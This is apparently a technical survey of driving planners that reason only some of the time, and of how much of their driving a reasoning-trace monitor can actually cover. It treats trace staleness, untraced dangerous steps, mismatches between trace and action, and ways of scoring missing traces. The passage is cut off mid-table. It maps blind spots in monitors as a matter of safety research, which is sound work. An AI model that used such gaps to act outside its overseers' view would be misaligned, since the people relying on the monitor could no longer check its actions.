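# Monitoring coverage gaps in dual-system and adaptive-reasoning driving planners

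## Why some driving planners reason only part of the time

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses where the car goes next. It takes in data from cameras and other sensors and produces a trajectory, a list of timed positions for the next few seconds. It repeats this cycle, called a planning step, with fresh data, often 10 or 20 times a second. Each new trajectory replaces the previous one long before the car has completed it, so the car drives only the first part of each trajectory, called the executed action.

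A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. A delivery van parked just before the crossing hides part of the pavement, and nobody is in view. One planner might hold its speed because the lane is free, and another might slow down. An engineer can see from the second trajectory that the car slowed, but not whether the van affected that decision.

Some newer planners can put the reason into words. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, traces how these planners developed. The first self-driving cars ran a chain of hand-built modules for perception, prediction and planning. Later systems used a single neural network to map sensor data directly to a path. Researchers then added vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text, which could describe a street scene but did not output driving actions. Current vision-language-action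 models, or VLAs, take camera images and text and output driving actions themselves. Many VLAs also write a trace, which is text about the scene and the intended driving, before or alongside the trajectory. For the crossing, a trace might read: "The van hides the right side of the crossing. A pedestrian could step out. Slow down and be ready to stop."

### A sentence takes longer than a planning step

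A language model processes its input, including any images, and then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DriveVLM*, timed both steps on the OrinX, an NVIDIA chip for cars. A model with 1.8 billion parameters took 0.23 seconds to process a prompt of about 1,080 tokens and 0.74 seconds to write 59 tokens, or two to three sentences. A model with 4 billion parameters took 0.57 and 1.33 seconds.

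At ten planning steps a second, the smaller model needs nearly ten steps to finish one short trace, and the larger one needs nineteen. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 13 metres with the smaller model and 26 with the larger, which may well be the whole distance to the van.

Tian and colleagues then tried the usual ways of speeding up a model: storing its numbers at lower precision, using fewer image tokens, and having the system predict several tokens ahead for the main model to check. In their fastest test, which also cut the vocabulary to the 1,024 most frequent words, the model generated 41 tokens in 0.07 seconds. Processing the input still took 0.27 seconds, so the model would have missed two planning steps even if it generated text almost instantly. The version they put in a car averaged 0.41 seconds per run, which is about four planning steps at 10 steps a second, or eight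 at 20.

These figures are from 2024, and hardware has since improved. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the company's Alpamayo family of driving VLAs, gives a latency of 99 milliseconds for road tests of the first Alpamayo model. That just fits within one planning step at 10 steps a second, but takes two steps at 20. Models have also grown. The newest in the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA tested it on a data-centre processor, where it used about 72 gigabytes of memory. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still described vision-language models as "too slow for real-time control". A small enough model with a short enough reasoning trace can keep up with a slow enough planner, but a larger model, a longer trace or a higher planning rate leaves less time to spare.

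Another reason to limit reasoning, besides the time it takes, is that more of it does not always improve driving. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaThinkDrive*, sorted test scenes into three levels of complexity and compared models that wrote a reasoning trace with models that answered directly. The traces helped at the two higher levels, but direct answers were better in the simplest scenes. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASSCG*, tried different fixed schedules for consulting a language model across 14 types of driving scenario, and in one type, never consulting it worked best.

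### Two designs

One answer is a dual-system planner, in which a lightweight fast planner issues a trajectory at every step while a slow reasoner, the large language or vision-language model, runs in the background. The fast planner uses the slow reasoner's last output, stored as cached guidance, until a new one arrives. At the crossing, the slow reasoner might start from an image taken 40 metres before the van and deliver its advice to slow down 0.4 seconds later. By then the fast planner has issued about four trajectories without that advice. The next few will use it, though it is based on an image taken further back along the street.

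The other approach, adaptive reasoning, uses a single model that writes a reasoning trace in scenes it classifies as hard and outputs the trajectory directly in the rest. If it classifies the crossing as easy because the lane is free and nobody is in sight, it drives past the van without writing a trace.

Both designs need a gate, a rule or learned component that determines whether reasoning runs. A dual-system planner may always have stored guidance for someone to read, but that guidance refers to an earlier moment. With adaptive reasoning, any trace belongs to the current scene, but there is nothing to read for scenes where the planner skips reasoning.

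### From DriveVLM-Dual to learned gates

Work on dual-system planners effectively began with DriveVLM-Dual, which Tian and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto presented in February 2024. Its vision-language model proposes a trajectory at low frequency, and a conventional planner refines it at high frequency. AsyncDriver, from the same year, instead passes the language model's internal features to the planner and reuses them across many steps.

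That left open when to consult the slow reasoner, and much of the later work addresses this question. Ang and colleagues review these attempts. FASIONAD calls the slow reasoner when the fast planner's predicted positions are uncertain. VLMPlanner has a vision-language model label the scene as simple or complex and uses that label to set how often to consult the slow reasoner. AdaDrive learns when to switch the language model on and how heavily to weigh its contribution. ASSCG, Ang and colleagues' own design from June 2026, is a small learned gate. At every step, it chooses whether to consult the slow reasoner again, reuse the stored guidance, or ignore that guidance.

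Adaptive reasoning was adopted in driving planners in 2025, following work on general language models. Researchers had already studied when those models should answer directly, since long reasoning takes a lot of computation and helps little on easy questions. AdaThinkDrive, by researchers at Tsinghua, the University of Macau and Xiaomi's car division, trains one model to answer both with and without reasoning, then rewards it for choosing the right approach. AutoVLA, also from 2025, uses training that discourages long reasoning.

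Papers in both lines of work often describe their planners in terms of fast and slow thinking, or System 1 and System 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The terms are useful, but a company that uses them may mean any of several designs.

### What the companies describe

Li Auto has the best-documented deployment. The first-hand account is the *DriveVLM* paper, which its engineers co-wrote. The production vehicle in their test carried two OrinX chips, one for the fast driving system and one for the vision-language model, and the two ran asynchronously. Later accounts come from trade press relaying company announcements. In *Li Auto sets up dedicated unit for end-to-end smart driving large model*, published by Gasgoo in July 2024, Gabriella reports that Lang Xianpeng, a Li Auto vice president, called the architecture the industry's first dual system on a vehicle. That October, the company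 began a full rollout to owners of five of its models with the AD Max driving package, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* (2024).

According to Li Auto, as reported in KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech*, the fast system suffices for 95% of routine driving, and the slow system handles the complex or unknown situations that make up about 5%. These figures look more like a design rationale than a measurement, and they don't show what share of actions come with an explanation.

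Li Auto has since moved to the VLA label. It presented MindVLA in March 2025. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reported that the company began sending a second-generation VLA to nearly one million users in September 2026. The label does not show whether a model still has a separate slow reasoner, since Gasgoo's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* (2025) described MindVLA as based on a dual-system architecture.

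Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes a two-speed design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published on its website. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for rare situations that require understanding the scene. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. Both components feed a decoder that generates the trajectory. The car itself runs smaller models with the same structure, distilled from the large ones (trained to reproduce their behaviour).

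Waymo does not give a figure in either post for how often the slow component runs, or mention a check that reads its text. The design includes some language, since a diagram in slides that Waymo showed at the 2026 MLSys conference lists "rationales & text tokens". The safeguard Waymo describes is a separate layer in the car that validates trajectories.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce a trace and a trajectory together, and NVIDIA does not describe a two-speed planner for them. It says the models are teachers that run in the cloud, which carmakers are to distil into smaller models for the car. The company expects the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* uses the phrase "dual-stack" for an AI driving system that runs in parallel with a conventional safety system, but neither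 system is a slow reasoner.

### How researchers train and score these planners

Many of the results in this field depend on one training method and two benchmarks.

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For one scene the model produces a group of different answers, and a scoring rule gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. GRPO then compares the answers with one another. The advantage of an answer is its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

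Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose four answers for the crossing earn rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, and the advantages are roughly +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. To prevent abrupt changes in the model, the method maximises the average of min(cᵢAᵢ, clip(cᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ), minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Here Aᵢ is an answer's advantage, and cᵢ is the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band. What the model learns depends on the reward, so if the reward is based only on the trajectory, a trace earns credit only through the trajectory it leads to.

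NAVSIM is a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The planner proposes a trajectory, and the benchmark works out what would have happened had the car followed it. Luo and colleagues describe the simulation as non-reactive, which means that the other road users do not respond to what the car does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

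NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying within the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the formula, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The bracket is a weighted average of progress along the route (EP), time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A trajectory with full marks except for a progress of 0.8 gets (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92. Papers usually multiply by 100, so AdaThinkDrive's reported PDMS of 90.3 means 0.903 on this scale. The formula has no term for the trace, so a planner can score well on NAVSIM with poor explanations or none.

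nuPlan, the second benchmark, offers closed-loop simulation. The simulator carries out the start of the planner's trajectory, moves the car, presents the new situation and asks for the next plan, so that errors build up as they would on the road. An open-loop test compares the plan with a fixed recording instead. NVIDIA gives the example of a car that changes lanes: in an open-loop replay the neighbouring car may simply carry on along its recorded path, as if nothing had happened. An episode in the nuPlan tests by Ang and colleagues can run to 150 steps, and they use a set of difficult scenes known as Hard20. Closed-loop tests of this length suit dual-system planners because old guidance does its harm over successive steps. A test that looks at a single trajectory would hardly show it.

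### Why people want to read the traces

For developers, a trace is primarily a debugging aid. NVIDIA advertises that it helps show whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. Suppose the car passes the parked van at full speed. If the trace describes an open view of the crossing, the model misperceived the scene. If it mentions the van but still recommends holding speed, the reasoning was bad. If it recommends slowing down but the trajectory doesn't slow, the failure occurred in generating the action. NVIDIA also uses traces in its safety validation, and suggests checking whether a trajectory matches the model's meta-action, a short label such as "yield" or "stop".

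Carmakers also use a system's decision process to inform people in the car. Li Auto's January 2025 update lets them follow it on the central screen, and *Li Auto rolls out OTA 7.0 system update*, by Gabriella, presents this feature as a way to build trust.

Safety researchers want models to write down their intentions before acting, so that a second system or a person can object in time. If a model writes that a van hides the crossing but plans a trajectory that keeps the car at 50 km/h, a monitor reading the trace would raise an alarm. A check on geometry alone would miss the mistake, because it would find a free lane and nothing to hit.

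Even where a trace exists, there is reason for caution. Jiang and colleagues point out that explanations from planners built on vision-language models have no formal safety guarantees. With distillation, a trace that a cloud teacher model generates for a recorded drive explains the teacher's trajectory, but the car followed the one from its own smaller model. A trace may also arrive too late, depending on its use. An engineer investigating a near miss can wait minutes for one, but a monitor meant to stop the car before the crossing cannot, because at 50 km/h the van gets 1.4 metres closer with each planning step of a tenth of a second.

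## What it means for a reasoning trace to cover an action

The log of a drive past the parked van may contain plenty of text and still leave the decision at the crossing unexplained. The nearest trace may describe the street 40 metres back, or recommend slowing down when the car held its speed. Coverage is the share of executed actions for which a usable trace exists and a monitor reads it in time. There does not seem to be an agreed way to measure this for driving planners, so the five conditions below are a working definition. A trace covers an executed action if:

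1. a readable trace exists;
2. it is recent enough, meaning that nothing important has changed since the observation behind it;
3. the planner used it when choosing the action;
4. it describes what the car did;
5. a monitor read it in time to change the action.

An engineer who investigates afterwards can drop the last condition. A trace can cover an action even if it is wrong about the scene. For example, a trace that overlooks the van can still cover the decision to hold speed.

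### Why all five are needed

A planner can have recent guidance at every step even when there is no text for a monitor to read. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a driving simulator. A large model updates the stored guidance every fourth step and a fast planner uses it at every step, so the guidance is never more than three steps old. A monitor that reads text can't use this guidance because it consists of keys and values, the arrays of numbers that a language model's attention layers compute from its input.

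*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the age of a slow background model's result while the planner is using it. The age starts at the delay between an observation and the first use of the result, then rises until the next result arrives. Its maximum is that delay plus the update interval, minus one step. In the paper's closed-loop test, the delay and the interval were both 1 second and a step was 0.1 seconds, so the age ran from 1.0 to 1.9 seconds. The background model in *SWIFT* stores numbers rather than text, but the same formula applies to a reasoning trace.

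Deciding when a trace is too old is harder. Ang and colleagues distinguish how long guidance stays valid from how long the planner keeps using it. In one straight-driving scene, consulting the slow reasoner again during the first 25 frames would not have meaningfully changed the planned motion. At the crossing, a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van immediately makes every earlier trace obsolete.

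Whether a model uses its trace is also separate from whether it acts as the trace describes, as *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out. Researchers can test for use by editing the reasoning and checking whether the trajectory changes, but this does not show whether the original reasoning described the original trajectory. The researchers therefore took scenes where the model's reasoning committed to moving left or right and counted how often the trajectory ended up on that side.

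A monitor can also leave gaps by being too slow to check every plan. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) timed one language-model judge that could check only about one plan in 38. They leave open how often a monitor needs to check.

### What others have called coverage

In research on language models, "coverage" already has a different meaning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whether a single chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A grader model scores this from 0 to 4. Five models averaged between 95% and just over 99% of full marks on hard problems they had solved. The score applies to a single trace, so a planner that wrote only one complete trace an hour could earn full marks from a grader that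 saw only its traces. The score also doesn't measure whether a trace reflects the model's real reasoning or matches its final answer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) combines this score with a legibility score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a zero on either makes the overall score zero. The five conditions work the same way, since a trace that fails any one of them doesn't cover the action.

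The closest published scheme is in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026). They want separate evidence on whether anyone can see the reasoning, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, whether researchers can isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, and whether a monitor can detect that behaviour. One of their experiments shows why. They gave a jury of language models some code, another model's security analysis of it with the full trace, and the correct answer. Even with all this, the jury graded only 42% of the analyses correctly for one model, when always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%.

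They propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should label each link it relies on as supported, unsupported or assumed. These labels would suit the five conditions well. Their scheme doesn't deal with the age of a trace, perhaps because a chatbot's answer comes straight after its trace, whereas a car keeps moving after its trace is produced.

### A 60-second drive

Suppose a dual-system planner drives for 60 seconds at ten steps a second, or 600 steps. A new trace arrives every 20 steps, based on an observation that is already 10 steps old. That observation is 29 steps old when the planner last uses the trace. If a trace is already stored at the start, the planner has one at all 600 steps, and its developer could truthfully report 100% coverage.

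Suppose the age limit is 20 steps, or two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. Each trace is then within the limit from age 10 to age 20, which is 11 of the 20 steps it serves. Across all 30 traces, that is 330 of 600 steps, or 55%. If the monitor has time to read only one trace in five, the 6 it reads account for 66 steps, or 11%.

Coverage reaches 11% only if the planner used every trace, every trace describes what the car did, and the monitor reads each trace instantly. If the monitor takes three steps to read a trace, it is too late for the first three actions, which leaves eight per trace and lowers coverage to 8%.

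Coverage also depends on the age limit. With a limit of 15 steps, only 30% of steps have a recent trace, and with a limit of 29 all of them do, so a coverage figure means little without its limit. Speeding up the slow reasoner may not help a monitor cover more steps. If traces arrived every 10 steps, all of them would stay within the 20-step limit. But a monitor that could still check only six traces a minute would cover 60 steps instead of 66, because each trace would be in use for a shorter time.

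### Coverage of dangerous steps

Most steps on most drives are uneventful, so the share of all steps says little about safety. A monitor's value depends on the dangerous ones, where following the planned trajectory would create a hazard. A monitor that only reads traces cannot flag a step that has none, so its success rate is a product:

P(caught given danger) = P(traced given danger) × P(flagged given traced and dangerous)

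An action counts as "traced" here if the monitor has a readable, recent trace in time to use it. The trace need not match the action, because a mismatch is often what the monitor should flag.

Suppose 30% of dangerous steps have no trace and the monitor flags 80% of the rest. It then catches 56% of all dangerous steps (0.7 × 0.8). A perfect monitor would raise that only to 70%. Cutting the untraced share to 10% would raise it to 72% with the same monitor.

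Safety engineers have long used a similar measure for hardware. In the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, according to a Schneider Electric glossary. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) applies the idea to machine-learning components, and its example shows how much data this takes. A component fails dangerously on about 0.2% of images, so 100,000 test images contain about 200 such failures. A detector that catches 85 of them has a raw rate of 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the test supports a rate of only about 30%. A similar test for a trace monitor would have to include dangerous steps without a trace, which are easy to leave out when researchers start from a collection of traces.

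The share of steps that have a trace doesn't show how many dangerous steps a monitor can catch. For example, two planners might each drive 10,000 steps, 100 of them dangerous. Planner A writes a trace at only 10% of steps, but its gate detects hard scenes well, so 95 of the dangerous steps have one. Planner B writes a trace at 90% of steps but skips those where the lane looks free, including 60 of the dangerous ones. A monitor that flags 80% of traced dangerous steps would flag 76 for planner A and 32 for planner B. A buyer comparing the planners should therefore ask how many hard scenes each gate misses.

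In a dual-system planner, timing can cause a similar gap. Suppose the pedestrian steps out during the 60-second drive. The slow reasoner starts from a new observation every 20 steps and takes 10 more to produce a trace, so between 10 and 29 steps pass before the pedestrian can appear in any trace. The car travels 14 to 40 metres in that time. Some of the traces the planner uses during this delay are less than 20 steps old, and a simple age limit would count them as recent.

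Even when a planner writes a new trace at every step, a monitor that reads the traces can miss unsafe trajectories. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes a trace each time it plans, and Yu and colleagues labelled 150 of its traces and trajectories by hand. They judged 17 of the trajectories unsafe, and all 17 had a trace, so P(traced given danger) was 100%. In 8 of these cases the trace was unreliable because it misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or didn't make sense. In the other 9, the trajectory departed from the trace 7 times and matched it twice. A monitor that used only reliable traces and compared them perfectly with the trajectories would catch 7 of the 17, or 41%. The scenes were chosen for variety, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary roads.

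### What to do when there is no trace

A monitor has to record something for a step without a trace, and the choice changes the results. Take 100 dangerous steps, again with 30 untraced and a monitor that flags 80% of the rest:

| A missing trace counts as | Alarm | Wrongly clear | Unknown | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% |
| Unknown | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56% |
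| Alarm | 86 | 14 | 0 | 86% |
| Left out of the count | 56 | 14 | – | 80% |

Leaving out steps that lack a trace makes the monitor look much better than it is, though researchers may have good reason to do it. Yu and colleagues, for example, compared rules for raising an alarm over several consecutive steps. They excluded any sequence with an untraced step because every rule needed the same complete data. A detection rate from such a test applies only to steps with a trace.

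Counting a missing trace as "no alarm" hides the coverage gap. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) study monitors that combine reports from several machines, such as a swarm of robots, when some reports get lost or an attacker blocks them. When a monitor reports no violation on supposedly complete evidence but one has occurred, they call this a silent false all-clear. They consider it worse than an ordinary missed detection because nobody reading the verdict can tell it from a correct one. Under their rule, "no violation" becomes "unknown" unless the monitor can account for all the evidence. Alarms don't need the rule, since the evidence that arrived is enough to prove a violation.

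Inconclusive verdicts are not unusual in this field. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, attributes them to observing only part of a system. Kekatos and colleagues prove that their kind of monitor cannot always avoid them if it must answer by a deadline. The core of their argument also applies to driving. Two cars might pass the van without writing a trace, one when the pavement behind the van is empty and the other when a child is about to step out from behind it. A monitor that reads only traces receives nothing from either car, so any definite answer it gives will be wrong for one of them.

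Raising an alarm at every gap catches more dangers but interrupts normal operation more often. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) uses the term "availability cost" for the normal operation a system loses because of its monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this for a vision system used in landing. All the monitors together correctly rejected about half of the error sources, at an availability cost of about 0.3. The car in the 60-second drive would lose far more normal operation if it slowed down at every gap, because 534 of its 600 steps lack a recent trace that the monitor has read. For such a car, "unknown" is more useful as a prompt for some other check than as a reason to brake.

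A monitor can also estimate how likely a violation is when parts of a trace are missing. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) does this for monitors that switch off at times to save computation, using a statistical model learned from complete recordings. This is harder with driving traces because a gate skips scenes that look easy rather than skipping at random. If the model were trained only on traced scenes, its training data would include few of the hard scenes that the gate wrongly skips, which are the ones it needs to assess. Developers could avoid this by making the planner reason in every scene while they collect the data.

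Knowing why a trace is missing would also help. In the scheme of Kekatos and colleagues, each machine numbers its events and regularly reports the latest number, so a jump in the sequence suggests a lost message and a long period without reports suggests a lost connection. A planner could similarly log, at every step, either the number of the trace in use and the time of the observation behind it, or a note that the gate skipped reasoning. The monitor could then distinguish a skipped scene from a late or lost trace, but not determine whether the gate was right to skip it.

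## How slow reasoning reaches the fast planner, and how old it is

Linking each logged step to a trace works only if the slow reasoner wrote one. In several dual-system planners, the fast planner receives something other than text, and some of these systems produce no text while driving. The form of the guidance determines what a monitor can read. It also affects how old the guidance gets, because writing text takes time.

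### A trajectory with a written trace behind it

DriveVLM-Dual gives a monitor the most text to read. Its vision-language model first describes the weather, time of day, road type and lanes. It then lists the objects most likely to matter and describes their appearance, motion and any special behaviour, such as a police officer's gesture. From this it derives a sequence of meta-actions, chosen from 17 types, and a decision with an action, a subject and a duration. At the crossing, these three parts might be "slow down", "the parked van" and "until past the crossing". Finally, the model writes the trajectory, also as text.

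Only the trajectory goes to the fast planner. Tian and colleagues describe this step as

W_fast = Planner([W_slow, f])

where W_slow is the slow model's trajectory, f stands for the fast planner's other input features, and W_fast is the trajectory the car drives. A planner that works by numerical optimisation starts its search from W_slow, while a neural planner takes it as an extra input. Neither has to stay close to it, so the written trace explains W_slow and may or may not explain W_fast. A monitor could measure the distance between the two at every step. The log would also have to show whether W_slow was in use at all, since the fast planner in the test car could "selectively receive" it.

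How closely the car follows W_slow probably depends on the fast planner. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, the slow model's trajectories were on average 0.40 metres from the human driver's path. The fast planner UniAD had an average error of 1.03 metres alone and 0.39 metres with the slow trajectory. VAD, a stronger fast planner, improved only from 0.37 to 0.31 metres. UniAD's error with guidance nearly matched the slow model's, which suggests that it relied on the guidance more than VAD did, although similar averages don't prove that the trajectories were similar.

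The trace in the test car may have been short, since the models wrote at most 59 tokens in the speed tests. A full description of the scene, several objects, a decision and a list of waypoints would hardly fit in 59 tokens.

### Labels

A meta-action carries much less information than a trajectory. In Senna, a planner from 2024, a vision-language model passes meta-actions to a separate trajectory planner. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Senna's four options for speed (stop, accelerate, decelerate, constant speed) and five for direction (straight, turn left or right, change lane left or right), which make 20 combinations. A monitor that reads "decelerate, straight" before the crossing can check whether the car slows down, but it can't determine from the label whether the van was the reason or how hard the car should brake.

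In *FASIONAD++* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the fast planner receives only part of the slow model's output. The slow model answers questions about the scene, traffic signs and important objects, answers a set of yes/no questions about the driving situation, and proposes meta-actions with a justification. The fast planner receives the meta-actions, converted into numerical features, and the yes/no answers. The yes/no answers pass through an information bottleneck, a training objective that pushes the planner's features to keep what matters for these answers and discard the rest.

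The justification is therefore readable, but the fast planner does not receive it as text. Even if the justification mentions the van, the fast planner may have received only "decelerate" and a few yes/no answers. A monitor that treats the justification as the reason for the car's action relies on the conversion having preserved its content.

The slow model also receives a camera image with the fast planner's proposed path drawn on it, so its text is partly a comment on an existing plan. The slow model runs only when the fast planner's estimated reward is too low or too uncertain. If that estimate stayed high and certain enough as the car passed the van, it would produce no new text.

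### A single vector

AsyncDriver passes on no words at all. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving*, use a language model with 13 billion parameters to process the map, the surrounding traffic and a list of route instructions such as "turn left", with distances. Normally, such a model would convert its internal state after the last token into the next word. AsyncDriver instead sends this state through a linear layer, which gives a vector ĥ, and feeds ĥ into the layers of the fast planner's decoder:

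sˡ⁺¹ = g · softmax(Q K_ĥᵀ / √C) V_ĥ + softmax(Q K_sᵀ / √C) V_s

Here sˡ is the planner's representation of the scene at layer l. The second term is ordinary attention, which compares the planner's queries Q with keys K_s computed from the scene. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights for averaging the values V_s. Dividing by √C, where C is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The first term does the same with a key and a value computed from ĥ.

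The learned number g scales the guidance. The paper calls it a gate, but it doesn't control whether the slow reasoner runs. It starts at zero, so the guidance has no effect at the beginning of training.

As the equation is written, ĥ is a single vector, so the softmax in the first term has only one key to weigh and always equals 1. The term then reduces to g · V_ĥ, which is the same for every query. A developer could log its size relative to the second term to estimate roughly how much guidance entered the calculation, but this would not show what the guidance meant.

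AsyncDriver's language model could probably write some reasoning, because its training included 1,000 examples with explanations generated by GPT-4, but the system doesn't prompt it to while driving. The only text in the driving loop is the route instructions, which come from hand-written rules.

During training, five small networks use the language model's features to predict the car's velocity and acceleration, the state of the traffic light, whether there are neighbouring lanes, whether the car needs to change lane, and whether it should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Chen and colleagues switch these networks off after training. Leaving them on would take little computation, and a monitor could then at least read "slow down" before the crossing. Anyone relying on that monitor would still have to assume that the fast planner used the same part of the features.

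### Stored keys and values

FastSlow-LMDrive, the simulator system that Li and colleagues built, passes a much larger object, a cache of keys and values, to its fast planner. Its slow side is a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, which adds the keys and values of four visual tokens to the cache for each new frame. The fast planner, a network of 337 million parameters, draws on this cache in all 32 of its layers. The system receives navigation instructions and occasional notices, such as a red-light warning, as text, but it produces no text.

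AutoMoT has a similar cache, but its fast planner also produces labels that a monitor can read. At every step, it outputs meta-actions for one, two and three seconds ahead, along with the trajectory. These labels are always up to date, and they show the planned actions but not the reasons for them. The slow side, a frozen vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, can write a chain of thought for complex scenes. However, the 80 milliseconds the paper reports for it cover preparing the cache, and a trace of several sentences would take extra time.

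A slow model can also produce text and a cache in the same run. In *TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project on robots that follow spoken-style instructions through offices, hospitals and streets, the slow model writes a short trace naming the critical object, its likely intention and the robot's resulting action. A monitor can read this trace, but the fast planner instead uses cached keys and values from the slow model's last layer.

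TIC-VLA also shows why developers might prefer guidance that people cannot read. In one comparison, the robot completed 40 of 85 simulated tasks when the fast planner received the cache, and 19 when the planner received waypoints. The researchers attribute the difference to the richer information in the cache and to waypoints that may no longer fit the robot's surroundings.

Leaving out the written reasoning also saves time. Without it, the slow model in TIC-VLA could update four times a second instead of once every two seconds. The systems with the most up-to-date guidance are therefore likely to be those that produce the least text, unless someone runs a second model just to produce a trace.

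### How old the guidance gets

Wang and colleagues' age formula for SWIFT uses three numbers: the slow reasoner's processing time τ, the interval T between its observations, and the length Δ of the fast planner's step. Rounding τ up to a whole number of steps gives the delay before first use, d = ⌈τ/Δ⌉ · Δ. The age then ranges from d to d + T − Δ and averages d + (T − Δ)/2.

If the slow reasoner can handle only one observation at a time, T can't be shorter than τ. Even when it runs without a pause, the oldest guidance in use is almost twice as old as the inference time. A developer who quotes only the inference time is therefore giving roughly the minimum age of the guidance.

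FastSlow-LMDrive is at the fast end. It runs 20 steps a second with an update every fourth step, so Δ is 50 milliseconds and T is 200 milliseconds. Adding a frame to the cache takes about 21 milliseconds and finishes within the step, so d is zero. The maximum age is therefore three steps, or 200 − 50 = 150 milliseconds.

That figure is in simulator time. The simulator pauses at each step until the planner finishes, and a complete step took 58 milliseconds of real time, including work outside the model. On a road, three such steps would take about 174 milliseconds while traffic kept moving.

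The same calculation for the other systems gives very different ages:

| System and setting | Delay d | Interval T | Age in use | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSlow-LMDrive, simulator | 0 s | 0.2 s | 0–0.15 s | 0–2 m |
| DriveVLM-Dual, car's chip | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5–0.9 s | 7–13 m |
| SWIFT, closed-loop test | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0–1.9 s | 14–26 m |
| TIC-VLA, small robot computer | 4.9 s | 4.9 s | 4.9–9.7 s | 68–135 m |
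| AsyncDriver, longest interval tested | 0 s | 14.9 s | 0–14.8 s | 0–206 m |

The rows for DriveVLM-Dual and TIC-VLA assume ten steps a second and a slow reasoner that starts again as soon as its previous result reaches the fast planner. AsyncDriver's delay is zero only because its simulator also waits for the model. TIC-VLA's robot walks, so it covers far less ground than the last column shows. But a car with the same delays would pass the van and the crossing before the first trace about them was ready.

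In TIC-VLA, the slow model took 1.7 seconds on a workstation processor, 3.4 on a laptop and 4.8 on the small robot computer. TIC-VLA accounts for this delay in control by giving the fast planner an effective latency at every step, which is the inference time plus the time since the last result came in. The planner also receives the distance the robot has moved and the angle it has turned since the observation. A trace monitor would need the same information, because "a person is two metres ahead" is out of date once the robot has moved a metre.

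### Training with old guidance

A fast planner trained only on current guidance will misread old guidance on the road, so developers make the guidance artificially old during training. In FastSlow-LMDrive, Li and colleagues drew a random number for each training example and hid that many of the latest cached frames from the fast planner. The planner still received the current camera frame and had to compensate for the missing ones. When the random number was larger than the number of frames so far, the cache contained only the instruction text.

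This made the planned waypoints more accurate. On recorded drives in weather conditions held out from training, the average error was 0.031 metres, compared with 0.037 for a planner trained only with an up-to-date cache. The frozen slow model's own output was off by 0.123 metres, but that comparison is uneven because only the new planner received the correct previous waypoints. Both versions of the new planner had an up-to-date cache in this test, so the result shows that the training helps in general, but not how much it helps when the guidance is old.

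For the closed-loop test, Li and colleagues used 32 short routes in one simulated town. The baseline was LMDrive, the public system from which they took the slow model. LMDrive needs 89 milliseconds per run, which is too long for a 50-millisecond step, so it plans at every second step and repeats its previous command in between. To find out how much of any improvement came from fresh commands, they also ran their new fast planner at this reduced rate:

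| | LMDrive | New planner, every second step | New planner, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
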